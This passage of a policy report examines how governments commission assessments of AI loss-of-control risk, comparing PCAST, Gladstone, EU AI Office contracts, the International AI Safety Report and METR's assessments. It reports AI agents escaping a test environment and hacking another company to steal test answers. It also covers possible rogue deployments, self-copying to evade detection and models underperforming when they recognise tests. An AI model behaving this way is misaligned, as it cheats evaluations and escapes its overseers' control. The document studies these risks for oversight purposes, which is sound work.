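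A direct line to the White House would be much less worrying if the centre still published its test results, because outsiders could compare them with what officials said about them. Without publication, nobody outside the government can tell whether the White House is listening to the testers or telling them what to find. When asked about the centre, the White House did not answer specific questions and pointed to the task force and the PCAST report.

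### The two commissions compared

PCAST has far more practical knowledge of the AI industry than the three people who wrote Gladstone's report did. The difference is smaller on loss of control, which those three had worked on for several years, while most PCAST members have spent their careers building companies. Neither group includes the range of specialists that the National Academies would normally look for.

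Gladstone had no right to see company records and depended on what people chose to say, but some developers' employees spoke frankly about their own managers. Those employees may be less frank in front of a panel of chief executives. PCAST's members can open their own companies' files, but none of the 13 comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those firms may not want to show confidential safety data to competitors. A government tester could examine the data for the council and pass on only its conclusions, if it had enough staff.

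Gladstone's business and reputation benefited if officials took the danger seriously, whereas strict new rules could cost PCAST members' companies a great deal. This is a reason to have each study reviewed by people with the opposite inclination. Gladstone did invite criticism from government weapons experts, but they were probably better able to judge its material on weaponization than on loss of control.

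PCAST's clearest advantage over Gladstone is that it will report to senior officials who have a deadline and can take proposals directly to the president. Gladstone reported to a bureau that could decide whether to monitor AI but could not license a developer or cap a training run, so most of its advice was for people who had not asked for it. Earlier studies written for officials like PCAST's usually led to some action when they proposed something specific, so PCAST's report may have more influence than Gladstone's even if its analysis is no better.

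## How do the EU, the UK and the international AI report obtain outside assessments?

Gladstone delivered a single report, and the White House has asked PCAST for one. The European Union has hired contractors to help its AI regulator for about three years. That regulator can order a company to change or withdraw a model. The United Kingdom pays for a recurring international review of the science and has hired an outsider to check its own testers' methods.

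### What the EU ordered

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those duties with a small staff. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models.

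In July 2025 the office invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, due by 25 August, BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported. The tender was worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way AI interacts with society. The sixth pays for software and computing to test AI agents. The loss of control lot had a budget of €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post that urged AI safety groups to bid. That is several times what the State Department offered for Gladstone's study, but it probably has to cover three years.

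The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists similar tasks for the contractors for the five risks. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. For example, a workshop on loss of control might conclude that an escaped agent would stay free only if it could copy itself to outside servers, pay for them and avoid detection. The contractor could then test an AI model for each ability, and the threshold might be the score at which officials should start questioning the developer. This approach resembles the event trees that Rasmussen's team used for reactors, but it does not include failure rates.

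The contractors then fit existing public tests into the risk model and build new ones that only the Commission can see. The new tests are secret because a developer could train its model on a published test, even by accident, and a good score would then mean little. However, the secrecy also prevents other scientists from checking the tests.

The contractors must also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, which should make it easier to compare models. On request, they carry out more complex studies, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses or measuring how much it helps people do something dangerous. They regularly brief the office on new models, incidents and safety measures.

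### Who won

For loss of control, the Commission hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). METR is a Californian non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. EquiStamp is an American company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, and Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks trends in AI. METR says it helps with the "approach and technical methods" for assessing loss of control, and that the contract provides a small share of its income.

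FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, a French organization that specializes in AI risk management. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the subcontractors include EquiStamp, and FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot with a group of research institutes and academics, and its work will run until the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

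By early December 2026, no results from the loss of control work appeared to be public, so outsiders could not yet judge whether the money was well spent. This does not suggest that the contractors have failed, because the contracts were only about a year old and much of the work is meant to be secret.

An earlier EU project is better documented. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's in-house research service had a pool of outside experts advise on how to decide which models the Act covers and when they might pose systemic risks. The experts produced six reports, and their work informed the Commission's guidelines for developers, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025). The Commission used this advice directly, but helping to define a law's scope is easier than estimating the chance that an AI system escapes control.

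### How a finding could lead to an order

The contractors only advise, but the Commission can act on their findings, which could serve as evidence for an order to a company. The tender notice links their work to three articles of the Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether developers comply, Article 92 lets it evaluate their models, and Article 93 lets the Commission request changes or restrict a model's availability. The Act lets the Commission call for measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern".

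These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers must now give the Commission information and, where necessary, access to their models. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can respond by evaluating the model. The panel can therefore raise a danger that officials have not asked about, which a contractor has less freedom to do. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out an evaluation. These experts must meet the same standard of independence, so an organization with AI companies as clients might be able to help design a test but not to run it officially.

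The Next Web reports that before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In late July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." The Commission's contractors had already been working for months, but contracts to design tests do not oblige developers to report anything.

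The Commission has drafted rules that would define access. The Act mentions programming interfaces, which let outsiders send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), access under the draft would also cover the model's weights, the computers it runs on and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The institute campaigns for stronger AI rules, but it makes a good case that testing through an interface alone would miss some risks. Testers would see how a model answers, but not what agents are doing inside the company or whether anyone is watching them.

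### How the international report is made

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs the report's secretariat. A British minister appointed the chair, Yoshua Bengio. He is a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning and is now one of the best-known people warning about its dangers.

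DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a notice from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the chair, Bengio, determines the report's final scope, selects the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting and reviews the result. He also convenes the international advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the January 2025 edition states that its writers had full discretion over its content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. That process gives governments more reason to accept the text, but it is slow and lets them weaken the wording.

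For the 2026 edition, DSIT needed an organization to recruit, employ and pay writers, designers and proofreaders. It awarded the contract without a competition to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio had founded. DSIT announced its intention to do so in April 2025 and published the award notice in May. The £720,000 contract ran from June 2025 to March 2026.

DSIT argued that the writers had to be accountable to the chair, and that only a contract with Mila, the chair's own institute, could ensure this. It also cited Mila's expertise and its many deep learning researchers, and recorded that it had assessed conflicts of interest. The argument is reasonable once Bengio is the chair, but his appointment was the most important choice. A minister made it directly, and procurement rules did not cover it. A chair with equally strong but opposing views might have chosen different writers.

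The international AI report has come out in several versions to keep up with the technology. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. A shorter update on what AI systems could do came out in October 2025, and another on technical safeguards came out in November. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

### Where its experts disagree

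The 2026 edition judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. It also warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes reassuring test results less informative. Some of its experts thought a loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others considered such catastrophes implausible, The Irish Times reported.

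A review of published research cannot easily settle this disagreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal evidence for a pilot assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, just after the international report came out. METR could test their most capable internal models, read the models' reasoning and see information about how the companies monitored their agents.

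METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents' means, motive and opportunity: what harm they could do, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to become substantially more feasible within months.

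These findings are consistent with the international report, because a small rogue deployment that staff can shut down is not a lasting loss of control. They are more useful than the report to an official deciding what to do next, because they identify which obstacle still prevents such a loss. However, the companies took part voluntarily, and no government commissioned the work.

### Have governments used it?

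There is some evidence that governments value the international report. Many nominated people to its panel, and the UK extended Bengio's appointment by a year and paid for the 2026 edition. It is much harder to trace any government decision to the report, partly because it recommends no specific policies.

The EU's Code of Practice is perhaps the most promising place to look for the international AI report's influence on policy. The Code lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must assess, and Bengio was one of the experts who led its drafting. The report's ideas may well have reached EU policy through him. But he would have brought similar views to the drafting without the report, so the report's contribution is impossible to isolate.

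### A £63,542.92 contract with one bidder

On 2 October 2025 the UK's science department (DSIT) awarded SaferAI a £63,542.92 contract to review AISI's methods for assessing risk. According to DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the award notice, the department did not advertise the work, received one tender and relied on an exception for services that only one supplier can provide. Officials gave the legal ground as an "absence of competition for technical reasons" and repeated that phrase in the space for an explanation.

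The idea behind the contract was good, because AISI belongs to the department and an outside review could catch mistakes that its own staff had missed, as Lewis's group did for the reactor study. But the budget was less than a tenth of what the department paid Mila, even though AISI's methods matter to many governments and companies.

The notice is only weak evidence that nobody else could have done the review. Officials may have preferred an organization they knew, or decided that a competition was not worth the trouble for such a small sum. Several winners of the EU tender had relevant skills, and the notice does not show whether the department approached them. The department had a wider choice for other work. In July 2025 it used a list of approved AI suppliers to hire a partner to help AISI test models' cyber and autonomous abilities, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals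 Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

The overlap between contracts is stronger evidence of a shortage. EquiStamp and FAR.AI each worked on at least two of the EU's risk lots, and four of the organizations in the tender also have ties to other governments.

| Organization | Subject of its EU work | Ties to other governments |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of control | Partner of AISI, which also funds it; member of a consortium convened by the US testing centre |
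| Epoch AI | Loss of control | Paid consultations for the UK's science department |
| SecureBio | Biological weapons | Contract with the US testing centre |
| SaferAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Review of AISI's methods |

Some overlap between assessments is useful. SecureBio (2026) plans to fit its existing test of virology skills into the Commission's framework, which is cheaper than having each government develop its own test. Developers also have fewer rules to learn if several regulators use similar tests.

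A flaw in METR's way of measuring agents could affect advice in Brussels, London and Washington at once, leading all three governments to make the same mistake. Officials might then take the agreement between them as confirmation, even though all three had relied on METR. Rasmussen's team underestimated the same kind of common-cause failure in pumps.

### Ties to the companies

The other problem is that some of these organizations work with the companies they may have to judge. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists paid work or other collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the EU AI Office. Epoch AI also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. According to Eulerpool's *Transparency in AI Research* (2025), critics said in January 2025 that Epoch AI had been slow to disclose OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI then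 used to demonstrate a new model.

Epoch AI replies that most of its money comes from grants and donations, and that it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. The largest donation it lists is $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements with industry about access to data, and does not make policy recommendations. It defends its AI shares by saying they would gain value if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. That is a sensible way for a charity to manage its money, but an assessor that owns AI shares also loses money if its findings lead a regulator to restrict the industry. A commissioner should at least ask how large the holdings are.

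METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it accepts a significant amount of free use of their models. It also advises companies on their safety policies, as its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes, so it may later have to assess a company that followed its advice.

METR has been unusually frank about how its need for access affected the pilot assessment. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have dropped out without the public knowing, and each could redact its own confidential information. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies led it to let them withdraw unannounced and to challenge relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly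 defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and says it noted any redactions that mattered to them. Readers cannot check this, because only METR and the companies know what was left out.

An assessor's duty of confidentiality to a company can also conflict with its work for a government. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and restricts who can see each (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). This protects a developer's secrets from leaks, but an assessor that learns of a danger under an agreement with a company might have no right to tell a government that also employs it. Whether it could do so would depend on both agreements, so officials should check this before they sign.

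The AI Office has started work on independence rules for the evaluators whom developers hire. In June 2026 it invited experts to an online workshop on them in July, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Applicants needed experience of evaluating models or a record of influential policy papers, so many participants probably came from organizations that the rules would cover. METR's staff had already contributed to a separate standard on the independence of outside evaluators. Few other people know enough to write such rules, but the Commission could also ask auditors or nuclear inspectors. They have dealt with similar conflicts of interest for decades and have nothing to gain from lenient rules for AI.

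The Commission's new powers could make assessors less dependent on the companies. A contractor has less reason to soften a finding if the law requires the developer to let it examine the model. Some pressure would remain, since METR would still need the companies' goodwill for all its work outside the EU contract.

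## How should a government commission an assessment of AI loss of control?

The European Commission's new powers may give its contractors access to AI companies, but much of what they learn there will soon be out of date. How quickly findings become outdated affects almost every other choice in commissioning an assessment, from the number of authors to the question they are asked to answer.

### How quickly a study goes out of date

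METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months, or roughly twentyfold in sixteen months. The last column of the table uses a slower doubling time of seven months, from a 2026 study of automated AI research by IFP, a think tank.

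| Duration | Example | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | A slow "rapid expert consultation" | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 120 days | The White House task force's deadline | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | First report of Baird's proposed commission | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 16 months | Gladstone's study, from invitation to report | 20 times | 5 times |
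| 2 years | A long study by the Office of Technology Assessment | 100 times | 11 times |
| 3 years | Slightly longer than a traditional National Academies study | 1,000 times | 35 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change either way would put the growth over 16 months between 16-fold and 31-fold. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since one plausible kind of error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

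It is much less clear how well the tests represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's reports of AI use inside their own companies. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

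Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A horizon a hundred times longer therefore doesn't make a model a hundred times as capable, much less a hundred times as dangerous.

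The calculation is still useful for planning. Even if horizons double only every seven months, the models available at the start of a 16-month study would have a fifth of the horizon of those in use when it came out. In its pilot assessment in early 2026, METR expected one important obstacle to a lasting loss of control to weaken within months.

### Rapid consultations and rolling updates

The National Academies have shown that they can work much faster than usual. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the White House science office and the health department asked them for help, and a standing committee first met on 11 March 2020. A month later it had completed 11 rapid expert consultations, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*. A separate network of social scientists produced 18 more over three years. Each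 took four to eight weeks, whereas a traditional consensus study takes slightly under three years, according to *Informing Decisionmakers in Real Time* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The consultations were quick partly because peer review was faster and partly because the questions were narrow. College leaders, for example, wanted to know how to test students for the virus, and the experts could draw on existing research and on what other colleges had tried. The committee's chair, Harvey Fineberg, described the consultations as snapshots of what was known at the time.

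The Academies' 2026 consultation on AI and cybersecurity used the same format for a question closer to loss of control. The National Academies asked three authors, who were solely responsible for the content, how AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders and what measurements could track the change. The authors expected AI to favour attackers in the near term. According to *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), they also warned that AI's cyber abilities were changing faster than anyone could measure them.

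The statement of task ruled out formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice. The authors could discuss options, but an official who wanted a recommendation would have had to choose among them. Three people also cannot represent the range of expert opinion on loss of control, which is much wider than on cybersecurity. The Academies do not seem to have addressed the subject yet. Kearney's September 2026 list of their main work on AI included nothing about loss of control.

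A full study has more authors, time to gather new evidence and a better chance of settling disagreements, but over three years most of its evidence about particular models would go out of date. The best compromise is probably to assess what changes slowly separately from what changes fast. A panel could spend its first four months mapping the ways control could fail and the safeguards against each, using event trees without failure rates. It could then publish a short update on which safeguards still work every four months and after any serious incident. At METR's estimated pace, the time horizon would roughly double between the regular updates.

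Frequent updates let officials put off a decision until the next one and give a sponsor more chances to press for softer wording. Shorter updates have nonetheless appeared between full editions of the International AI Safety Report.

### What to ask

The terms of reference should name loss of control explicitly, because people asked to cover all of AI will probably deal with its worst dangers only in passing, as JASON did in 2017. For example, a bipartisan task force in the House of Representatives published a 273-page report on AI in late 2024 that used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote, according to *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety* by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Naming the danger may presume the answer, which was part of what went wrong with Team B. A commissioner can reduce that risk by also asking for the best evidence that loss of control is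 unlikely.

Commissioners often want a probability, as Congress did in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and a number is easier to check later than a phrase like "more likely than not". But nobody has the failure data to calculate one for AI, and expert opinion varies enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, the worried participants and the sceptics stayed so far apart that an average would have described almost nobody's view. Panel members could more usefully give separate forecasts for precisely defined near-term events, such as an AI agent running on outside computers for a week without its developer's permission. Readers would start to learn whose judgement to trust within a year or two.

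A commissioner can instead ask what conditions would make the risk unacceptable. IFP recommends a version of this for automated AI research. The government would identify the activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them in advance. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its staff and computing power towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP argues that people who disagree about AI's future could still agree on a threshold. This is plausible, because a sceptic who thinks AI will never reach the threshold has little to lose by accepting it.

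Companies may design systems to stay just below a threshold, and a model that recognizes a test may perform below its ability. "Unacceptable" is also a value judgement, which technical experts have no special authority to make. The National Institutes of Health commissioned a separate ethical analysis for its gain-of-function review. A similar division would work here, with the panel describing what becomes possible at each level of capability and elected officials deciding how much risk to accept.

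The quickest option is to review developers' own arguments that their systems are safe, because the arguments already exist and finding a flaw in one takes less time than assessing a danger from scratch. Reviewers of the Kansas laboratory found serious errors in the department's estimate without producing their own. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 is a small precedent in AI. As part of it, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR added that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

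Such a review depends on the companies' honesty, and reviewers who follow a developer's argument may overlook the same dangers the developer did. The review would also miss any developer that has not written an argument. It is still a sensible place to start. The main product should probably be a set of conditions to watch for, with probabilities only for events that somebody can later check.

### A recipient who has to answer

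The terms should set a date for a public reply and name an official who can act on the study. Earlier assessments usually led to traceable action when they proposed something specific to someone with a decision to make, whereas JASON's sponsors can shelve a report without explanation. The official's reply would state which recommendations the government accepts, who will carry them out and why it rejects the rest.

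An official who must answer a report in public has more reason to try to influence it beforehand, and a hostile official can reply with a page of generalities. Congress can also use its control over funding, as it did with the Kansas laboratory. It could withhold part of an agency's budget for buying AI systems until the agency had answered the panel's main criticisms.

### Access to unreleased models and incident records

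Incident records are the closest thing AI assessors have to the failure data that reactor engineers used. IFP notes that after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar but less complex incidents. A panel would need the underlying records, including those of near misses that never became public. It would also need access to unreleased models, because companies may use their most capable systems internally before releasing them.

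Companies have fair reasons to resist giving outsiders access. Each additional person with access could leak a trade secret or help a thief steal a model, and a company may be less candid in its own records if it expects outsiders to read them. But METR's pilot showed that voluntary access can work. A government without the EU's legal powers should agree on access with developers before the panel starts work, because negotiations could easily take up half of a 120-day study.

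IFP recommends that Congress require developers to report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It also recommends giving CAISI, the US testing centre, at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. A better-funded CAISI could run tests for a panel, so the panel would not need to build its own laboratory.

### Secret and public versions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the rules on redaction matter. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the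 redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a serious reason, because a study of dangerous progress should not speed up that progress. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic and Naam could each be right about different passages, but readers cannot tell which ones.

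In a government study, the developer should be able to request a redaction but not approve it. A security-cleared official from outside the office that commissioned the study could decide within a few weeks. The recipient and the relevant legislative committees would get the full text. The public version would mark each redaction and state whether a conclusion relied on the removed text. Officials can also be too secretive, as the Pentagon was with OTA's chapters on Soviet countermeasures, so the panel should be free to publish its objections.

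### Authors, dissent and renewal

AI developers' employees and shareholders should give evidence but not write the conclusions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer already applies this rule to experts with conflicts of interest. The rule excludes some of the people who know the most capable models best, but former employees who have sold their shares could supply some of the missing knowledge. The panel writing the conclusions should include people who fear loss of control and people who doubt it, although a balanced panel may agree only on vague statements.

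Independent reviewers should read the draft before publication. The National Academies ask their reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the report answers the question it was set, not whether they agree with the findings. A sceptic could therefore review an alarming report fairly. The Academies also keep reviewers' comments confidential, which encourages frankness. Because AI loss of control is so disputed, the panel should also publish the main objections it did not accept, with its reasons.

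Panel members who disagree should be able to publish a dissent. Critics of the study will quote it, and some commissions avoid divisive subjects for that reason, but this assessment would fail its purpose if it left out the hardest question. Dissenters on AI could help readers more than the Cold War footnotes did by naming the evidence that would change their minds. The panel could then look for that evidence in its next update.

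The commissioner should fund the panel's whole term, perhaps two years, at the start. JASON nearly closed when a contract lapsed, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of a review. But permanent funding would give members who want to keep their posts a reason to find that the risk persists. A fixed end date would help, as would having someone other than the official the panel advises decide on renewal.

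Governments should avoid relying on a single team. METR already plans to assess near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. An official panel would add more if it used some different tests and different people.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Several people have proposed ways for the US government to study these risks. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department official, wants Congress to create a bipartisan commission that would issue an initial report in six months. Its members would include the leaders of relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts and representatives of the public interest and business, including AI developers. It would ask what role the federal government should have, what duties developers and users of AI should have, how companies and governments should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent.

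Baird's main precedent for the speed is a task force that the Markle Foundation set up in April 2002, when Baird ran the foundation. Within six months, the task force had a plan for intelligence agencies to share more information. Baird writes that agencies began to adopt the plan and that the 9/11 Commission later took up its ideas. The example suggests that six months can be enough to write a plan for reorganizing the government. But none of Baird's four questions covers how an AI system could escape control or how well current safeguards work. The commission would need a technical study to find out, and Congress would have to pass a law and appoint the members before the commission could start work.

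The Center for American Progress, where Baird is also a senior fellow, has made a different proposal. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* calls for a temporary committee of legislators from both chambers to deal with the danger of automated AI research. Its members could vote for their own proposals, an advantage that helped the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. But they might also just repeat their parties' disagreements. In 2011, a joint select committee on the federal deficit ended without agreeing on a plan. Legislators would also still need outsiders to assess the technology.

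The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, favours an investigation by Congress. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants Congress to examine "systemic failures" with a view to regulation. Existing committees could start without a new law, and many can already compel testimony. An investigation of past incidents would probably produce better evidence than a panel that relied on volunteers. But it would reveal less about dangers that have not yet caused an incident, and witnesses may be more guarded at televised hearings than in private interviews.

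*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A rapid consultation takes four to eight weeks, so a panel could give its advice before that wait ended.

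Evaluators inside the companies would see problems much sooner than a commission could, but they might come to share the outlook of the people they worked beside. Baird also supports embedded reviewers and wants the government to require them immediately, without waiting for a commission.

These proposals are mostly compatible. Evaluators could supply current evidence, an investigation could obtain the records of past failures, and an independent technical panel could judge what the evidence and records mean. A commission or joint committee could then turn the panel's findings into law. If Congress will pay for only one new body, the panel is probably the best choice, because the others would all need someone to judge the evidence.

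### Objections to another study

Some people object that the time for studies has passed. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, from CBS News, reports that in September 2026 a group of House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Almost two years earlier, the Center for AI Policy had complained that Congress needed "more than careful analysis". The objection is strong because politicians do use studies to postpone decisions. The law that creates a panel should therefore state that no agency may cite the unfinished study as a reason to delay other action, such as incident reporting, which would be useful whatever the panel concluded.

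Another objection is that the industry will capture any study. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total. Moran proposes rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment so that legislators have a source of advice other than the companies. Some opponents of regulation mean a different kind of capture. David Sacks, who co-chairs PCAST, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Rules on who may write the conclusions would reduce both risks and matter more than the choice between a commission and a committee, but they would not stop companies from lobbying against the findings afterwards.

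An assessment of loss of control may also draw attention away from other harms, because a prominent study of one danger can make it look like the most important, and the testing centre has few staff to spare. IFP discusses loss of control alongside AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks, and the possibility that a company could gain too much power by keeping its best models to itself.

Officials could commission a separate study of each major harm and state that the order of the studies does not rank the harms. This would be better than adding every harm to the same study, where each would get less attention, as AI did in RAND's study. Some of the evidence would serve more than one study. For example, a panel with access to unreleased models would learn how far they were ahead of the public ones, and IFP worries that this gap could concentrate power.

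### Specimen terms of reference

These terms are an illustration, and no government has adopted them.

> The Panel will assess whether AI systems could act outside anyone's control in the next 24 months, and how people could regain control. It will describe how control could fail, from an agent that evades its developer for a week to a permanent loss, and assess the safeguards against each failure. It will review leading developers' safety arguments and identify unsupported claims. It will also identify observable conditions that would make each failure much more likely, but ministers will decide what risk is acceptable. Members will give individual probabilities for precisely defined events, or explain why they cannot. The Department will secure access to unreleased models and incident records before work begins. Members may have no financial interest in AI developers or their suppliers,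 though developers' staff may give evidence. The Panel will report to the Secretary within 120 days, then every four months for two years, and the Secretary will answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days. The Panel will publish its reports and any dissents. An independent security officer may remove protected material, and the Panel will mark each removal and state whether a conclusion depends on it.
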